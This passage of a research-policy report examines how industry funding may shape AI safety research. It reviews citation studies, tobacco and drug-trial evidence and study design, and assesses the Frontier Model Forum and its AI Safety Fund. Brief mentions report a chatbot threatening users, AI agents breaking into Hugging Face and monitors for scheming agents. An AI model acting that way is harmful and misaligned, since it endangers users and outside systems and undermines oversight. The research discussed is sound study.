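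Small samples cause trouble when other people cite them. Gnewuch and Ruas mention earlier work in which 59 percent of papers on AI's social effects in "top AI journals" had an author with financial ties to big technology companies. That figure comes from Abdalla and Abdalla, where it represents 10 of 17 opinion pieces, all from *Nature* and *Science*.

### Citations and insularity

Gnewuch and Ruas also asked whether company-funded papers have more influence on other researchers. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit money and 10 for papers with no declared funding. The difference has some innocent causes. Companies build widely used tools, and anyone who uses PyTorch, a programming library from Meta, may cite the paper that introduced it.

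Their headline comparison is much weaker. They state that 12 percent of company-funded papers had high citation impact, compared with 4 percent of other funded papers and 2 percent of unfunded ones. These percentages are each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each, so each group has its own citation threshold. Company-funded papers needed 570 citations to count, while publicly funded papers needed 893. The index also grows more slowly than the number of papers, which favours the smallest group, here the company-funded one. They also mistakenly treat a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations as explaining 13.3 percent of the variation. The share explained is the square of the correlation, or about 1.8 percent.

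The claim that company-funded research is insular also needs care. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than the average across funding types, but publicly funded and unfunded papers had a stronger tendency to cite their own kind. Company-funded papers also cited slightly more recent work, which was 4.79 years old on average, compared with 5.03 years for unfunded papers.

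### Where AI safety papers go missing

A count of AI safety research would run into problems that a count of journal articles on social media does not. The most basic is that the standard databases leave out much of the work. When *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared company and university research, OpenAlex, a large free index of scholarly work, contained no papers from Anthropic, one of the main funders of safety research. The study collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's publications from the companies' websites but did not do the same for Meta.

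One incomplete record can distort a citation total. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data lacked the full record for OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including that paper would have raised their total for all of OpenAI's work, 17,709, by nearly three-quarters.

Much safety work never reaches a conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to AI safety and that researchers often release new results as preprints and blog posts. Blog posts rarely have a funding statement, and a database that extracts acknowledgements will count a post without one as unfunded. The Emerging Technology Observatory warns on its *AI safety* page that even some records of ordinary articles lack the authors' affiliations.

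Filling these gaps can also introduce bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled 1,780 safety papers, partly from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. That suits their comparison of the topics of AI safety and AI ethics, but it would make a count of industry ties partly circular, because adding another company laboratory to the list would raise the share of tied papers. According to their title page, one of the two researchers is affiliated with Google DeepMind, so an affiliation count would include their own paper.

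Deciding what counts as safety research also introduces error. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used a language model to sort papers into AI ethics, AI safety or neither, based on their titles and abstracts. This method is quick and repeatable, but companies and universities may describe similar work in different words. If company scientists are more likely to put "safety" in an abstract, the model will be more likely to count their papers as safety research. Having people sort a sample without seeing the authors' names would show how large that problem is.

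Rankings also depend on how a study divides credit. Under fractional counting, a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI. In Strauss and colleagues' data, companies had 383 of 1,178 safety and reliability papers by whole counting, or 33 percent. By fractional counting, they had 255 of 693, or 37 percent. The effect on a single organisation can be much larger. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, Google DeepMind has 42 papers if each paper belongs to one main organisation, and ranks behind MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and the Mila institute in Montreal. If every listed affiliation counts, it has 107 and ranks first.

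Fractional counting is reasonable for measuring who produces research but unsuitable for counting conflicts of interest, since one industry-tied author out of ten still has something to declare. Counting only first authors would be worse. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took affiliations directly from the papers of two conferences, found that joint papers mostly had academic first authors.

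Counting affiliations also misses people who have changed jobs. *What holds AI safety together* mapped who had written with whom in 200 safety papers. Fewer than a tenth of the authors had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60 percent of the quarter who most often linked researchers who had not worked together. Most had moved in mid-career. A former company scientist who now publishes from a university would look independent in a search of current affiliations.

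### A count for AI safety

No study appears to have counted industry ties across AI safety papers. The closest is *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which retrieved the full text of about 2,300 safety papers and verified that about 600, or 26 percent, had a connection to a safety organisation or funder on its list. The list includes non-profits and philanthropists as well as companies, so the 26 percent is not an industry share. Open Philanthropy was the most frequently thanked philanthropic funder, in 120 papers. The tally also leaves out authors' earlier jobs and any grants that did not fund the paper itself.

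A proper count could begin with a random sample of 400 papers, which gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The sample should include conference papers, preprints, and reports or posts on organisations' own websites, with a separate result for each group. Checking five authors per paper at fifteen minutes each would take about 500 hours, or roughly three months of work for one person.

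For each author, the investigators would record current employment, jobs and joint papers from the previous three years, company grants, and free credits or special access to models. The three-year window is chosen for convenience, so they should also publish the result for five years. They should record philanthropic money in a separate column, noting any AI shares the donor is known to hold, so that a grant from Coefficient Giving isn't counted in the same total as a salary from OpenAI.

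To estimate what they had missed, two teams could search separately, one through acknowledgements and affiliations and the other through CVs and company announcements:

estimated number of tied authors = (found by team A × found by team B) ÷ found by both

If team A finds 60 authors with industry ties, team B finds 80, and 40 are on both lists, the estimated total is 120. The teams have found 100 between them, so about 20 are missing. The formula assumes that appearing on one list does not make an author more likely to appear on the other. In practice, both teams will find famous collaborations and miss quiet consulting, so the number missing is likely to be higher. Asking a random subset of the authors for a full private declaration would be a better check, if enough of them answered.

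The results should separate papers with ties visible to readers, papers with ties not visible to readers, papers where a thorough search found no ties, and papers where the records were too incomplete to judge. Investigators should also record when each tie began so that others can use the count for before-and-after comparisons.

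## Testing whether funding changes topics and conclusions

After sorting papers by industry ties, investigators can compare the groups' topics to look for an agenda effect and their conclusions to look for a funding effect. Researchers have compared topics in AI, but only between companies' own staff and universities. The best-developed comparisons of conclusions come from tobacco and medicine, and a disputed one comes from energy policy.

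### Comparing topics

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They used a keyword search and then a language model to narrow these to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

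The companies concentrated on alignment (training a model to behave as people intend) and on testing, mostly before release. Work on ethics and bias was far more prominent at the universities. Overall, about one in six of the companies' papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with about one in eight of the universities' papers.

The study's most quotable result is that only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. It is easy to read these as shares of the 1,178 safety papers. They are in fact shares of all the generative AI papers, after dividing credit among co-authors' institutions:

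| | High-stakes areas | Other papers | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 217 | 3,361 | 3,578 | 6.1% |
| Companies | 67 | 1,460 | 1,527 | 4.4% |

The study's table of totals is also easy to misread. It lists 1,178 safety papers and 8,261 papers under "All Generative AI". The two figures must be added to reach the total of 9,439, so the second must exclude the safety papers despite its label.

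A standard test of whether the gap exceeds chance divides it by its standard error, using the share for both groups together (5.56 percent):

z = (0.0606 − 0.0439) ÷ √(0.0556 × 0.9444 × (1/3,578 + 1/1,527)) ≈ 2.4

If companies and universities were equally likely to write about these areas, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about 2 times in 100, which is below the usual threshold of 5 in 100 for statistical significance.

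However, this result depends on which topics are counted. Medicine accounts for 53 of the university papers and 9 of the company papers. Several of the universities have medical schools, which could explain that difference without any commercial motive. Without the medical papers, the shares are 4.6 percent for universities and 3.8 percent for companies, and a gap that size would occur by chance about one time in five. Without misinformation as well, the company share is slightly higher. Companies also wrote about hallucinations, coding errors and other inaccuracies at twice the universities' rate (1.6 against 0.8 percent). Paying customers notice those faults, so commercial incentives may well affect what companies study, but they don't push companies away from every problem that appears in use.

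The percentages could also include papers that don't examine any risk. The researchers found the high-stakes papers by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "hospital", "financial" and "marketing", so a paper on forecasting share prices with a language model could count as work on a high-stakes area. Only 26 percent of the medical papers and 18 percent of the finance papers also counted as safety research.

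The chance calculation treats every paper as a separate decision, but eleven institutions produced them all, and Google DeepMind produced 969 of the 1,527 company papers. A policy change at one laboratory could therefore shift the figure for all companies. Strauss and colleagues suggest that DeepMind may be withholding research for competitive reasons. If so, its published topics are a poor guide to what its staff study.

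More fundamentally, the study compares employees with academics, so it cannot show how company money affects academics. Besides commercial incentives, Strauss and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference, the view that the danger comes from the model itself and its possible autonomy. They think this view spread from companies to some university centres. People who hold it would choose to work on alignment over hospital software whoever paid them. The figures are reasonable evidence that companies and universities published on somewhat different subjects up to March 2025. Describing the field today would require a recount, particularly because the study found hardly any company work on the safety of AI agents, which have since become much more common.

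The tobacco industry's Center for Indoor Air Research allows a better test because it chose projects in two ways. Outside scientists reviewed one set, worth $11.2 million from 1989 to 1993, and tobacco executives reviewed another, worth $4.0 million. Bero reports that 70 percent of the scientist-reviewed projects concerned pollutants other than tobacco smoke, while almost two-thirds of the executive-reviewed projects concerned second-hand smoke. Most of the executive-reviewed projects measured people's exposure rather than their health, and the industry used data from some of them at government hearings. Both sets had the same source of funding, so the difference suggests that who chose the projects affected what they studied. An AI fund could allow the same comparison by having company staff pick some grants and an independent panel pick others.

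### Reading an odds ratio

Studies of conclusions usually report an odds ratio, which people often misread. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives the counts needed to work one out:

| Who paid for the trial | Results favoured the sponsor | Results did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry alone | 279 | 24 | 303 |
| Industry together with others | 85 | 21 | 106 |

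The odds of an outcome are the number of cases where it happened divided by the number where it did not. The odds of a favourable result are 279 ÷ 24, or 11.6, for trials that industry alone paid for, and 85 ÷ 21, or 4.0, for the other trials. Dividing 11.6 by 4.0 gives an odds ratio of 2.9, where 1 would mean no difference. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 5.4, so the data are compatible with a modest difference or a very large one.

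The shares of favourable results were 92 and 80 percent, so favourable results were only 1.15 times as likely in the first group (92 ÷ 80), even though the odds ratio was 2.9. Odds ratios are close to risk ratios when an outcome is rare, but further from 1 when it is common, as favourable results are here. All 409 trials had some industry funding, so the table cannot be used to compare them with independent trials.

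### Tobacco and medicine

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published the best-known test of this kind. They examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking to see what distinguished the ones that found no harm. They had predicted that these reviews would tend to be of poor quality, appear outside peer-reviewed journals and have authors affiliated with the tobacco industry. They also controlled for each review's topic and year of publication.

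Only industry affiliation was associated with the conclusion. Bero later described the effect as "about 90 times more likely", but the figure is an odds ratio, so this wording overstates the effect. Suppose 10 percent of reviews by unaffiliated authors found no harm, which is odds of 1 to 9. Odds 90 times higher would be 10 to 1, or 91 percent. Affiliated authors would then be about nine times as likely to find no harm, which is still a large difference.

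The main confounder is industrial selection, since tobacco companies had good reason to approach scientists who already doubted the danger. The industry itself argued that journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect, so independent reviews exaggerated the harm. That argument failed on passive smoking, but its logic is sound, because a gap between funded and unfunded papers does not show which group is wrong.

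Medicine has the most evidence because, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains, most trial reports declare their funding and trials within a field are often similar enough to combine. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled 75 papers that had compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* appeared in 2017, from a search that ended in 2015, and Bero was one of its authors too. It gives risk ratios:

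| Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

If 60 percent of independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, a risk ratio of 1.34 would mean that about 80 percent of sponsored studies did. The last row suggests that some of the difference arises when authors write up their results, since sponsored studies' conclusions matched their results less often. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

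The main confounder is that companies do not test the same things as everyone else. A company may run a large trial only once a drug looks promising, or may compare it with a weak treatment. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) reduces this problem by comparing trials within the same meta-analysis, which reviewers had considered similar enough to pool. It covers 2,725 trials from 264 meta-analyses and divides the odds ratio from commercially funded trials by the odds ratio from the other trials. A ratio below 1 means that the treatment looked better in the commercially funded trials.

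The overall figure was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, which shows no clear effect. But the team had decided in advance to separate studies of funding as such from studies of whether the funder was in a position to influence the trial. The figure was 1.06 for funding as such, again with no clear effect. It was 0.88 for trials with a high risk of funder influence, meaning those trials exaggerated the benefit by 12 percent on average. This is a reason for anyone building a case on the four links to check whether the funder had control over the work before drawing conclusions from a grant.

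The matter is not settled. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues describe a larger database of 4,936 trials in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. A preliminary analysis of about a fifth of it gave 0.90 for commercial funding (interval 0.84 to 0.96). The matched comparisons also don't contradict Cochrane, because a company could report every trial accurately and still get more favourable conclusions than anyone else by choosing comparisons in which its drug will do better.

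Of those 4,936 trials, 35 percent had no reported funding source. Counting such papers as independent misclassifies any that industry funded, which usually makes a funding effect look smaller than it is. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, a study of reviews on artificially sweetened drinks, addressed this by repeating its analysis without the papers that didn't disclose their funding.

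In *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, Roig-Loscertales (2026) argues that researchers should abandon the notion of funding bias. He uses a case study to argue that no one can assume industry-funded studies produce different results, and he objects to treating private money as a kind of original sin. He is right that funding alone doesn't show that a particular study's conclusion is different, because even with a risk ratio of 1.34, many sponsored studies reached the same conclusion as independent ones. But one case can't refute an average across thousands of trials, and that average gives readers a good reason to check sponsored studies more carefully.

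### Gas money and university energy centres

Tests outside medicine are rare. Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia* describes a search through about 14,000 peer-reviewed articles on conflicts of interest, bias and research funding. Seven of them discussed fossil fuels.

*Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (Almond, Du and Papp, 2022) examines policy reports, which are much less uniform than drug trials. The study covered more than a million sentences from 26 university centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to Russell Sage Foundation's *How Funding Sources Impact University Energy Center Attitudes Towards Natural Gas*. The software VADER scored each sentence from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive) by looking up its words in a list. Centres with fossil fuel money were more favourable to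 natural gas than to renewable energy, while centres less dependent on it were more favourable to renewables. The effect is a difference in tone, so nobody can convert it into a share of reports that endorsed gas or compare its size with Cochrane's.

Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*, criticize the method. Jason Bordoff has a stake in the answer because he belongs to Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, one of the centres that the study classed as fossil-funded, but readers can check his objections. VADER measures the mood of a sentence that mentions gas, not the writer's attitude to gas. It gave "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas" a positive score of 0.735. About a third of the 1,556 Columbia "sentences" were scraps of tables, page headers and footnotes, and VADER scored almost 80 percent of these as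 positive. The second most pro-gas passage from the centre was a list of references.

Bordoff and Heal then asked ChatGPT for the attitude to gas in the same 1,556 passages:

| Attitude to natural gas | VADER | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 68% | 24% |
| Neutral | 16% | 65% |
| Negative | 16% | 11% |

This shows that VADER badly overstated how much the Columbia reports praised gas. The gap between centres could still be real, because Bordoff and Heal rescored only the Columbia reports, and VADER may have inflated every centre's score by the same amount. Somebody would have to rescore all 26 centres to find out.

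Their objection to the comparison group is stronger. Columbia's centre writes about pipelines, markets and Russian exports, while many of the centres with less fossil money write mainly about climate and sustainability. A report on Europe's gas supply will discuss gas differently from a report on emissions, whoever funds it. Almond, Du and Papp accept that their study does not show causation. The centre adds in *Response to Nature Climate Change Study* that contributions are general gifts that it can allocate as it chooses. If so, donors don't control how the money is allocated, but the centre may still want to keep them happy.

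The same critics' *Comments on Almond et al* (2025) points out that the study also scored sentences about oil, and that the centres with less fossil money were more favourable to it, even though most of the donor companies earn far more from oil than from gas. A defender of the study could answer that the companies most needed academic help with gas, because they could present it as a cleaner fuel. That may be true, but it would be more convincing if the researchers had written it down before they saw the scores.

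### Which finding would an AI company want?

Everyone involved knew that a cigarette company in 1990 wanted reviews to conclude that passive smoking was harmless. It is less certain which conclusions an AI company wants. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that an industry facing regulation gains when risks look unproven, and that companies disclose selectively, as when Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. By that reasoning, a funding effect would appear as too many reassuring papers. But a developer can also gain from a paper that finds its model dangerous, if readers take the danger as a sign that the model is powerful.

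| Finding | Why a developer might welcome it | Why a developer might dread it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on its model stop misuse | It reassures customers and regulators | It has little reason to |
| Its model can help with dangerous work | It advertises the model and supports rules that small rivals cannot afford | It invites delays, lawsuits and restrictions |
| Models that anyone can download are the main danger | It keeps its own models private | It publishes its own models |
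| Evidence of a risk is too weak to justify a law | It avoids the cost of complying | It has campaigned for such a law |

Investigators who decide which direction of effect to predict after seeing the data can find a funding effect almost anywhere. They can say the money bought reassurance if company-funded papers are more reassuring, or hype if they are more alarming. Even if they choose the direction beforehand, testing the four findings in the table separately, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, gives a 19 percent chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent (1 − 0.95⁴).

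Investigators should publicly register their prediction before anyone codes a paper. The prediction should state which finding counts as favourable, which companies it applies to, and the evidence that those companies wanted it, such as lobbying letters that predate the papers. Where the evidence of what companies wanted is mixed, as it is for dangerous capabilities, investigators should leave the question out of the main test. They can still report any difference, but they should not call it bias in the company's favour.

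### Designing the study for AI safety

*Funding Sources and Values of NLP Research*, a Stanford student project by Raman, Sarin and Wei, used language models to identify who had funded papers in the neighbouring field of language processing and which values the papers expressed. Its best method identified funders with 95 percent accuracy, so much of the sorting by funder can probably be automated. But the project examined values rather than conclusions, and testing whether funding changes conclusions requires comparing papers that answer the same question.

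A suitable question is whether a released model's safeguards stop a determined user from getting dangerous help. Researchers can reasonably disagree about the answer, and a developer almost always prefers "yes" for its own model. The developer may prefer "no" for a competitor's model, so the main test should include only papers on the funder's own models, with papers on competitors' models analyzed separately.

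Investigators would sort papers into four groups: those by company staff, those by outsiders with company money or special access, those where a thorough search found no company tie, and those with too little information to tell. The main comparison is between papers by outsiders with company support and papers with no tie found. It should exclude papers by staff, because a salary is a different kind of tie from a grant. As in the study of sweetened drinks, the investigators should run the analysis both with and without the papers whose ties are unclear.

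Researchers should match each company-supported paper with an unsupported paper that tested the same model, or one of the same generation, within about six months. Safeguards change quickly, so two papers may disagree only because the developer fixed a fault between the tests. The two teams should also have had similar access to the model. A team that a company allows to test a model without its filters can find faults that other teams miss, which would make company support appear to produce harsher papers.

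Matching on method is a harder choice, because it removes the effect of industrial selection. Investigators should match on method if they want to know whether money changed anyone's conclusions, but not if they want to know whether it changed the overall balance of published evidence. Reporting the gap both with and without matching would show how much of it comes from funders' choice of researchers.

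**Blind coding.** Someone outside the coding team removes authors' names, affiliations, acknowledgements and obvious references to their earlier work, and replaces the names of companies and models with letters. Two coders then independently judge whether each paper found the safeguards adequate, inadequate or mixed. They should code results and conclusions separately, since Cochrane found that the two agree less often in sponsored work. The VADER dispute shows why coders should judge what a paper concluded about the safeguards and ignore how positive its tone is.

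Agreement between coders needs a correction for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two coders agree on 85 percent of papers and would agree on 50 percent by guessing, kappa is 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.70. After coding the papers, the coders should guess which ones had company support. If they do much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

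A language model could do some of this coding cheaply, but Coqueret, Llull and colleagues warn that it can give different answers to identical requests, even with deliberate randomness turned off. Investigators should run each paper several times, keep every answer and check a sample by hand. They should also avoid using a model from a company under investigation. Strauss and colleagues used an OpenAI model to classify papers that included OpenAI's own. Nothing suggests that this biased their results, but a critic could fairly ask whether it did.

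**Before and after the first grant.** Matched papers still cannot show whether a researcher's views came before the money. For that, investigators need the same people's work from both periods, alongside similar researchers who never received company support. The figures here are invented:

| Share of papers finding safeguards adequate | Before the grant | After the grant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
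| Newly funded authors | 60% | 75% | +15 points |
| Similar authors without company support | 50% | 60% | +10 points |

The two groups differed by 10 points before the grant and by 15 points after it. The original 10 points reflect who got the money, and the additional 5 are the estimated effect of the grant. Both groups also became more positive, perhaps because the safeguards really improved, but the estimate excludes this shared change. It assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the grant. Investigators can partly check this assumption by seeing whether the groups moved together in the years before the grant.

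Rejected applicants would make the best comparison group, because they also wanted the money. The AI Safety Fund must have turned some down. Investigators can use the same table to test for changes in topic by replacing the share of reassuring papers with the share of papers about problems that appear after release.

### How many papers the study needs

The number depends mostly on how large an effect the investigators want to be able to detect. For a test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference:

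papers per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of papers without company support that reach the favourable conclusion, p₂ is the same share for company-supported papers, and 7.84 is the constant for those two error rates.

| Unsupported papers | Company-supported papers | Papers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% favourable | 80% favourable | 79 |
| 60% favourable | 70% favourable | 353 |
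| 60% favourable | 65% favourable | 1,467 |

The difference in the first row is roughly the size of the effect in Cochrane's review, but 79 papers per group is too few in practice. If coders misjudge one paper in ten in each direction, a true difference between 60 and 80 percent shrinks to one between 58 and 74 percent, and the requirement rises to 134 papers per group. Papers by the same team also tend to have similar conclusions, so they provide less information than the same number of papers from separate teams. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (papers per team − 1) × the correlation between papers from the same team. With three papers per team and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 1.6, which raises the requirement to about 215 papers per group, or 430 in total.

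There may not be 215 company-supported papers by outsiders on whether safeguards work. Investigators could pool several questions, provided they decide in advance which answer to each counts as favourable. They could also run a smaller study and state its limits. With about 50 papers per group, they could reliably detect only a gap of about 25 percentage points or more, even if the coding were perfect and the papers fully independent. A study of that size that found no difference could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in medicine.

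A company or fund could get a clearer answer with much less work by drawing lots among the proposals near the cut-off, which reviewers often cannot rank with any confidence. Only chance would then separate the winners from the losers, so investigators would not have to guess which researchers were similar before the funding. The funder would have to publish the list of losers, or at least give it to someone independent, and agree not to see the coding of topics and conclusions until it was finished.

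## Judging industry forums and standards committees

A joint industry body can define good practice for the companies that fund it. Five questions help establish whether it could act against their wishes.

| Question | Where to look | Answer that suggests independence |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits and votes? | Bylaws, board list | People without company ties hold enough votes to block a decision |
| Who pays? | Accounts, tax returns, fee schedule | The body could survive the departure of any one member |
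| Who sets the scope? | Charter, work programme, calls for proposals | Outsiders can add a subject that members would rather avoid |
| Who can publish against members' wishes? | Publication policy, grant contracts | Staff and grantees decide, and members may only comment |
| Can the body expel a member? | Membership rules, past decisions | The rules give grounds and a hearing, and the body has used them |

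The answers show who could stop unwelcome work, not whether anyone has. A body with poor answers may still produce sound technical reports.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Member companies hold every seat on the Frontier Model Forum's board. The Forum's annual report lists six directors, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. At least four work in policy or public affairs, and none has a job title in safety research.

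The Frontier Model Forum's founders had planned a role for outsiders. The launch announcement, *Our purpose*, promised an advisory board within months, "drawing from a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". A later version of the Forum's governance page said that a global advisory board would inform the work, but the current page mentions only the board of company representatives. An advisory board could have objected in public, even though it could not have outvoted the companies.

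The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members paid equal fees, each paid about $500,000 in 2025. In that case, the Forum could probably survive losing one member, though it could not survive a decision that offended all six.

The members also set the scope, which is mainly biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 24 briefs, technical reports and research updates. Eleven have biology, nuclear, cyber or security in the title, and none mentions bias, privacy, children or jobs. The Forum states this focus openly and is entitled to specialise, but officials would be wrong to treat its list of dangers as complete. One brief covers adversarial distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Members have both security and commercial reasons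 to prevent this.

The same page lists five comments to American agencies and testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026, although the Forum says it does not lobby. Its claim can still be true, because American lobbying law exempts public testimony and replies to published requests for comment. An investigator who searches only lobbying registers would therefore miss both the comments and the testimony.

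The annual report describes one brief, on biological thresholds, as "emerging industry consensus" and another as the preliminary thinking of member firms. Such briefs are useful for learning what the companies agree on, but they are unlikely to contain a finding that one of them rejects.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists what a company must do to join: acknowledge the risks publicly, publish guidelines for managing them, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and support outside evaluations. The page gives no procedure for removing a company that stops meeting these requirements. It also sets no minimum score on the White House commitments, which researchers have used to grade the members. The bylaws may contain an expulsion rule. American non-profits that applied for tax exemption must show the application to anyone who asks, and it usually includes the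 bylaws. An investigator could also ask whether the Forum reviewed OpenAI's membership after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016, looks more independent than the Forum on paper. It is a charity rather than a business association, and it takes philanthropic as well as company money. Its board was split equally between company and non-company directors, and its partners include universities and campaign groups. In 2019 it published a report criticising software that courts use to predict reoffending. But while outsiders' board seats gave them a say in what the partnership published, they had no power over what the companies did. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes.

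### The AI Safety Fund after Meridian

The Forum's annual report calls the AI Safety Fund a $12 million initiative. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000, and the second gave just over $5.2 million to 11, an average of about $473,000. The fund's page lists company and philanthropic donors without amounts, so it does not show what share the developers paid.

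The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, initially ran the AI Safety Fund. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described this administration as independent and promised that results would be public. It also said the first grants would go to "solicited grantees", so the first round was not an open competition. The fund would pay only for research on deployed models, which excluded models that companies were still testing or using internally. This rule may simply have been practical, since outsiders can rarely get access to those models.

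The second round's open call for proposals closed in January 2025, while Meridian was still in charge. Meridian announced in June that it was closing, and the Forum took over the round, awarding the grants in November. Researchers who had applied to an independent administrator got their answer from a body whose directors include employees of all four corporate donors. The grant announcement mentions a "rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers. Meridian's reviewers may have ranked the proposals before the handover, which dated score sheets would show. If they did, the change of administrator made little difference to this round.

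An unofficial copy of the AI Safety Fund's transition notice, if accurate, presents the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. That connection may well help the fund choose useful projects and get researchers access to models, but the transition also removes the separation from developers that an outside administrator provided. The remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped" projects on urgent bottlenecks, which gives whoever defines the bottlenecks more control than an open call would.

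The fund had already chosen broad subjects under Meridian. AI Safety Fund's *AISF Cybersecurity RFP* (2024) asked for benchmarks and for uplift studies, which compare people working alone with people using an AI system. AI Safety Fund's *AISF AI Agent Evals RFP* asked for ways to verify agents' identities and test their safety, but welcomed other relevant topics. The 11 winning projects follow these calls closely. They include a detector for disguised biological threats at the California Institute of Technology, a study of cybersecurity work with and without AI at Morgan State University, and Apollo Research's monitors for scheming, in which an AI agent covertly pursues its own aims. The fund had also invited work on synthetic content, but none of the winning projects' titles mention it.

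The Forum has publicised at least one result that was awkward for a donor. In April 2025, the Virology Capabilities Test reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. This is some evidence that the Forum doesn't simply suppress unwelcome results, but the result may not have been very unwelcome, since developers can also gain from evidence of danger.

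The other output in the annual report is a set of about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models help with bacterial weapons. In December 2025 it was still awaiting a review of whether publication would be dangerous. The review is a sensible precaution, but an investigator should find out who conducts it and whether a donor can prolong it.

Neither output evaluates a named company's conduct. Apollo's public complaint that OpenAI had restricted its pilot study shows that a grantee can criticise a donor, although the fund did not pay for that study, judging by its grant list. Stronger evidence would be a funded report that found one donor's safeguards clearly worse than another's.

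### How cigarettes passed the machine test

Besides funding research councils, tobacco companies helped to write the test that governments used to measure cigarettes.

CORESTA, a tobacco research association of companies and laboratories, was founded in 1956 and developed measurement methods that then went to the tobacco committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Countries vote on ISO standards through their national standards bodies, and many of those bodies sent tobacco company employees to the committee. In 2001 Stella Bialous and Derek Yach used internal company files to show that the industry, through CORESTA, played a major part in producing both the evidence and the proposed standards.

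The ISO test uses a machine that takes a 35-millilitre puff once a minute. Many "light" cigarettes have tiny holes in the filter that let in air and dilute the smoke. The machine leaves these holes open, but smokers often cover them with their lips or fingers and take larger or more frequent puffs to get the nicotine they want. A harsher test used in Canada blocks the holes and takes a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds.

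Suppose air from the holes makes up 80 percent of each ISO puff:

smoke drawn through the tobacco per minute, ISO test = 35 × 0.2 = 7 ml

smoke drawn through the tobacco per minute, Canadian test = 55 × 2 = 110 ml

The second figure is almost 16 times the first. Tar per cigarette rises by less because the cigarette burns down faster. In 2018, the Dutch public health institute retested 100 brands and measured from about twice to more than twenty times as much tar with the Canadian method as with the ISO method.

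Company files also show that British American Tobacco studied how smokers compensate and considered designs that would give low readings on the testing machine but more smoke to a person. European law then limited tar to 10 milligrams per cigarette and required the ISO method to check it. Few cases show reliance on an industry's method so clearly, because here the law required it.

The companies shared responsibility with the American government, which adopted a very similar machine test in 1967 while acknowledging that no machine could reproduce human smoking. Engineers had designed the ISO method to give consistent results across laboratories, and it did that well, but it was a poor measure of what smokers inhaled.

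An AI safety test could fail in the same way. If a safeguard stops 99 percent of dangerous requests, a laboratory that tries each request once will report a 1 percent failure rate. But a user who tries 100 independent variations has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A committee should therefore include people who know how users behave and have no product that needs to pass the test.

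### Europe's AI standards committee

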